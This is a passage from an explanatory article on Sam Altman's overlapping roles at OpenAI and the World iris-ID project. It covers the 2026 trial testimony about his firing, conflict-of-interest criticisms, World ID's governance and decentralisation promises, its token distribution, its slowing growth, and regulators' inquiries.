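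The former directors had to explain the firing again in 2026, when OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk took the company to trial over its conversion to a for-profit business. In a video deposition, Toner cited a "pattern of behavior related to his honesty and candor", resistance to oversight, manipulation of the board's processes and the executives' concerns, according to a Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. Ilya Sutskever, another of the four, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, Bloomberg Government reported in *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His doubts therefore began well before WLD launched in July 2023. Altman testified that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board",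 SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The jury sided with him against Musk, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*, but it ruled on Musk's claims, not on whether the directors had been right to fire Altman.

The trial did examine Altman's other investments. Shivon Zilis, who had left OpenAI's board before the firing, testified that a possible deal with Helion, a fusion power company, had made her uneasy because Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had both invested in it. They had disclosed those investments to the board. Musk's lawyer also showed the court a list of Altman's holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI, worth more than $2 billion in total at the end of 2025. *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (Reuters, 2026) names Helion, the payments company Stripe and the chip maker Cerebras among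 them, but not Tools for Humanity. That absence is consistent with the lack of any known contract between World and OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of what the board was thinking in 2023, since the list covered only companies that had dealt with OpenAI.

If outside projects did worry the directors in 2023, Altman's plans for custom AI chips were a more obvious concern than World. The Conversation noted that in the months before the firing, he had been pitching investors on new AI ventures, including custom chips for training very large models. OpenAI needs huge numbers of such chips, so a chip company of Altman's could have become one of its main suppliers.

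## Does Altman gain too much control over both AI and human identity?

Critics have objected to Altman's roles in both OpenAI and World since 2023. World is not known to sell anything to OpenAI, whereas a chip company owned by Altman would have sold it chips. Some critics say he profits both from a problem that OpenAI helps create and from World's remedy for it. Others fear the power that World's controllers would have if most websites required a World ID. Altman has promised that users will eventually control World, but some people doubt this because of OpenAI's history.

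### Profiting from the problem and the remedy

Elizabeth Renieris, a privacy expert at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, made the best-known version of this complaint to Schwartz in November 2023: "One Altman entity manufactures a problem, and the other sells a solution." Torpey gave a newer example in October 2026. OpenAI launched the video app Sora 2 in September 2025, and realistic AI videos of Altman quickly filled its feed. World now sells a badge that shows who on a Zoom call is a real person.

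Trevor Traina, the chief business officer at Tools for Humanity, says Altman's two roles are "the absolute opposite" of a conflict of interest. He gave two reasons in an April 2026 conversation, reported in Benzinga's *Sam Altman Builds AI Trust Problems and Solutions at Once* (2026). He said that Altman saw AI would cause problems with identity and worked on a solution at the same time, and that World is an open protocol any company can use, whether or not it makes AI.

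World's openness doesn't answer Renieris, whose complaint is about incentives. It would be a better reply to fears that World would favour OpenAI over Google or Anthropic. According to Coinlive, the latest version of World ID lets the protocol and the issuers of credentials charge fees. The more companies use World, the more its backers stand to gain, so openness may even strengthen the incentives Renieris objects to.

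Traina's other reason doesn't help much either. Altman may have foreseen the danger and built the remedy in good faith, and still be badly placed to judge how much of the danger OpenAI should permit. OpenAI has to decide how clearly to mark AI-generated videos, how hard to pursue people who run fake accounts with its models, and whether its own services should ask for proof of personhood. Altman has a conflict of interest in these decisions, even if he never acts on it, because his stake in World gives him a reason to prefer the choices that leave more demand for World.

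Altman probably has little incentive to make OpenAI behave badly for World's benefit. Billy Perrigo, who reported on the Orb for TIME, pointed out that Google had released a realistic video generator, Veo 3, the week before. The need for World would therefore exist however OpenAI behaved. World is also much smaller than OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion in 2025. PitchBook, a data company, valued Tools for Humanity at around $2.5 billion, according to TechSpot's *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers* (2026). But Altman used to present himself as having no financial interest in OpenAI, as Toner complained, and if he still owns little of it, World could matter more to his own fortune.

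The usual way to handle such a conflict is to disclose it and stay out of the decisions it affects. There is no public record of whether Altman recuses himself when OpenAI discusses proof of personhood.

Irina Raicu, who directs the Internet Ethics program at Santa Clara University, raised a more practical objection. She told Benzinga that having the same person behind both the problem and the proposed solution "is going to make people distrust the solution". People could distrust it even if Altman did nothing wrong, and that distrust would hurt World more than most companies, because World needs nearly everybody to join.

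### If most websites required a World ID

Perrigo wrote in TIME that he wanted to know what power Tools for Humanity "might concentrate in the hands of Altman". He accepted that the internet will almost certainly need some proof of humanity. But he argued that if the Orb became part of the internet's basic infrastructure, Altman would benefit from the spread of AI content and have significant influence over a leading defence against it. People might have to join World to use social media at all.

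The danger comes from the same feature that makes World ID useful. In *Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?* (Bateman and Pickles, 2026), a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, Nick Pickles, the chief policy officer at Tools for Humanity, explained that when a dating app bans an abusive user, the user can't come back under another name, because the app recognises the World ID. If the people running World refused somebody an ID, or cancelled it by mistake, the Orb would recognise that person's irises on a second visit, so they couldn't start again. This would be a nuisance if few websites asked for a World ID, but it would come close to exclusion from public life if most did.

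World's controllers could also use their position to raise fees or decide where to put Orbs. Pickles said the company would not operate in countries that reject its approach to privacy. The fear is mainly about access, since spying on users would be harder. The zero-knowledge proof shows a website only that a unique human is present.

Divya Siddarth, founder of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, told TIME that "something in this direction is necessary". Her main question was whether the system would be centralised, which she called "a big security nightmare that enables a lot of surveillance", or would preserve privacy, as World says the Orb does. Centralisation and privacy are separate questions, however, because a system can keep its users' names secret and still let one organisation decide who gets in.

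Pickles told Bateman that he expected "a range of different solutions" and that each platform would choose how much proof to ask for. That would limit World's power, because a person without a World ID could use something else. *Personhood credentials* (2024), written by a group that included OpenAI researchers, describes a similar arrangement. TIME reported that the group came from 25 universities, nonprofits and tech companies, and quoted the paper's warning of "a significant risk that digital institutions will be unprepared" for AI agents overwhelming other activity online. The paper proposes credentials that let people show they are real without revealing who they are. Governments or other trusted institutions could issue them, and they need not involve biometrics.

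With several issuers, no single issuer could shut a person out, but websites would lose their exact count of people. If a site accepted credentials from five issuers that each gave one to every person, somebody could open five accounts. That would be tolerable for a site under attack from a spammer with a million accounts, but not for someone handing out money or counting votes. World began as a plan to hand out money, which needs a single register of everyone. Several registers could solve the bot problem that Blania now talks about most well enough, so the case for World being the only register is weaker than it was in 2019.

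### What Tools for Humanity has handed over

Altman shares some of this worry. He told TIME it "would be bad" if "an early crew had a lot of control over the protocol", meaning the technology beneath the Orb, WLD and World ID. Tools for Humanity proposes to decentralise the protocol by gradually transferring control to users. It would remain a for-profit company and could charge websites, but competitors could build their own apps and Orbs.

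The legal transfer has gone furthest. According to a copy of an earlier white paper on World DAO's site, Tools for Humanity has given the World Foundation the patents on the Orb and its iris recognition, the brand and the protocol's smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). This supports Blania's statement at OpenAI that the Foundation holds the intellectual property. The Foundation has no owners or shareholders, according to Biometric Update's *World rebrand comes with governance shuffle promise of decentralized ownership*.

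But the Foundation has not been very independent of the company. In December 2023, Schwartz found that two of its three directors were early employees of Tools for Humanity and that its website did not name the third. Its head of protocol, Remco Bloemen, had also come from the company. The directors matter because the Foundation also manages the project's token treasury and is responsible for funding the project's operations, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol*.

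Tools for Humanity was also the only maker of Orbs in 2023, and no second manufacturer has become publicly known since. Blania told Schwartz that his company would one day be just one of many, and that developers could invent ways to verify people without iris scans. The designs are public, but an Orb costs thousands of dollars to make, and a competitor also needs the Foundation's permission to add one to the network. Somebody has to approve Orbs, because a rigged one could certify humans who don't exist.

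*Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) quotes Sada's assurance that everything is "open source and auditable". This assurance is about what the Orb does with a photograph, and it leaves open who will decide next year's rules.

Those decisions are supposed to pass to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a body whose members govern by voting. The Foundation's founding documents, quoted by Biometric Update, require the board to carry out the DAO's recommendations "with best efforts", subject to the law and to the directors' fiduciary duties (their legal obligations to the Foundation). But the directors would presumably be the first to judge whether a recommendation conflicted with those duties, which gives them some room to refuse.

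Altman's control would also depend on who gets to vote. The white paper envisages a role for holders of World IDs, of tokens, or of both. One vote per World ID would give Altman the same say as any other holder, whereas his power under a system of one vote per token would depend on how WLD was distributed.

Users are due to receive 75% of all WLD through sign-up rewards and referral bonuses, according to TIME. The rest goes to backers and staff, including Altman and Blania, whose individual shares are not public. Most of the coins were not yet in circulation in 2025, so these insiders could hold more than a quarter of those that were. If users had claimed only a tenth of the total supply and kept all of it, while insiders held their full quarter, insiders would own about 71% of the coins in private hands. Insiders may have sold many of their coins, and Altman told TIME he assumed that most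 holders had already started selling. But users sell too, and large investors have been buying. World raised $135 million from token sales in May 2025 and another $52.5 million in July 2026, Torpey reported.

World has set no date for completing its decentralisation. Blania told Schwartz in 2023 that he would not publish a timeline because people disagreed about what decentralisation meant. The company's white paper that year called community governance "perhaps the most formidable challenge of the entire project". A later version sets out stages, the last of which requires technical changes to the protocol as well as changes to operations and governance. The critical newsletter pleasuretoburn asks why World didn't build a decentralised protocol from the start. The hardware is a fair excuse, since somebody had to pay for the Orb and make it secure before anyone could share control of it,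 but that excuse gets weaker as the Orb matures.

By late 2026 the company had handed over property, published designs and set up a way for users to instruct the board. There is no good evidence that users could yet overrule World's founders.

### OpenAI's history as a reason for doubt

Perrigo wrote in TIME that Altman "has a pattern of making idealistic promises that shift over time". OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit board's control, and in 2024 Altman proposed a change that would have weakened that control. Fortune reported that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. They warned that the plan would remove important safeguards.

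The nonprofit kept control of OpenAI in the end. Its interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026) describes a special class of share that lets the nonprofit control OpenAI's board even if it sells its 26% stake. This complicates the claim that OpenAI simply broke its promise.

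It isn't very reassuring about World, though. Bracy's headline credits campaigners with getting California to step in, and state officials could do so because OpenAI had a charity's obligations. World's promise is harder to enforce, and without a timetable, nobody could say at any point that Altman had broken it.

When Perrigo asked why the public should believe that Tools for Humanity would give up power, Altman predicted "continued decentralization via the protocol" and said "the network will be owned and governed by a lot of people". He was restating the promise, and did not say what would force anyone to keep it. Millions of people could each own a small part of the network while a few make the decisions, as in most large public companies. Altman became irritated when Perrigo pressed him on trust, and told him, "I understand that you hate AI, and that's fine."

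### How much power World has now

About 17.9 million people had a World ID in April 2026, according to company figures reported by Axios, and roughly 1.1 million of them lived in North America. The total was less than 2% of World's goal of one billion. TIME had reported 12 million in May 2025. If World kept adding people at the same pace, it would need about another 150 years to reach its goal.

Growth then seems to have slowed. In July 2026 the investor Eightco (2026) said Orbs had verified "more than 18 million" people. It also gave a larger figure, 39 million, which includes everyone who has joined the network, with or without an Orb check.

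Tools for Humanity told staff about layoffs on 8 June 2026. TechSpot reported that the company, which employed more than 500 people, didn't disclose how many would go and that its memo cited a change in strategy and priorities. Senior people had already left. InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026), a Ukrainian account of Business Insider's reporting, lists the information security chief Adrian Ludwig, the privacy chief Damien Kieran, and the heads of research, devices and personnel. Kieran had defended World's refusal to delete all iris data. A former employee blamed some of the departures on culture and management.

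World also plans to concentrate on a few places, including San Francisco, New York, Japan and South Korea, and to reduce its physical presence elsewhere, according to Coinlive. This makes a register of all humanity less likely, but it could still give World power over particular groups, because website operators and employers care about how many of their own users or staff have a World ID. For example, a bank could require one from all its traders even if 99% of the world's people had never seen an Orb.

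The Zoom product that World released to business customers in October 2026 is an early example. Torpey says it compares the face image from the Orb with a live selfie and with frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears on the person's video. The badge lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend that to 30 days. World offers to put an Orb in the client's office so that "any employee can verify". An employee whose boss wants the badge is much less free to refuse than someone who passes an Orb in a coffee shop.

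The demand behind that launch is hard to judge, because two of the first five partners gain if others follow their example. Pantera Capital had bought WLD, and so had Bain Capital's crypto arm.

Altman doesn't control human identity online and, on current numbers, isn't close to doing so. Critics are mostly describing what would happen if World succeeded, so its weak growth doesn't show they are wrong. But it does leave time to settle who governs World before many people depend on it.

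### What officials have looked into

Regulators' orders against World have mostly concerned consent and biometric data, and none of the known grounds involve Altman's two roles. Kenya's High Court and the Philippine privacy regulator both found that offering tokens had undermined people's consent. Torpey reported that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

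Other officials have asked about Altman's outside interests, but in connection with OpenAI. On 8 May 2026 the US House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him about possible conflicts of interest. Its main example was the fusion company Helion, in which Altman had invested $375 million in 2021. According to press reports cited in the letter, he later proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million, at a price that would have increased Helion's value more than sixfold. Some OpenAI employees reportedly avoided an internal chat about the deal because they feared their messages would end up in court.

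Ten Republican-led states have also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine OpenAI's stock market filings with special care. The West Virginia Attorney General's press release *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* quotes their letter, in which they accuse Altman of "a history of self-dealing and serious conflicts of interest". Neither the press release nor the House letter mentions World.

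The House committee's request was broad enough that it could still turn up something about World. It asked for OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015 and all documents about the audit committee that the board reportedly set up, after Altman's return, to review conflicts involving him and other senior people. If OpenAI has made a rule about his dealings with World, those documents are a likely place to find it.
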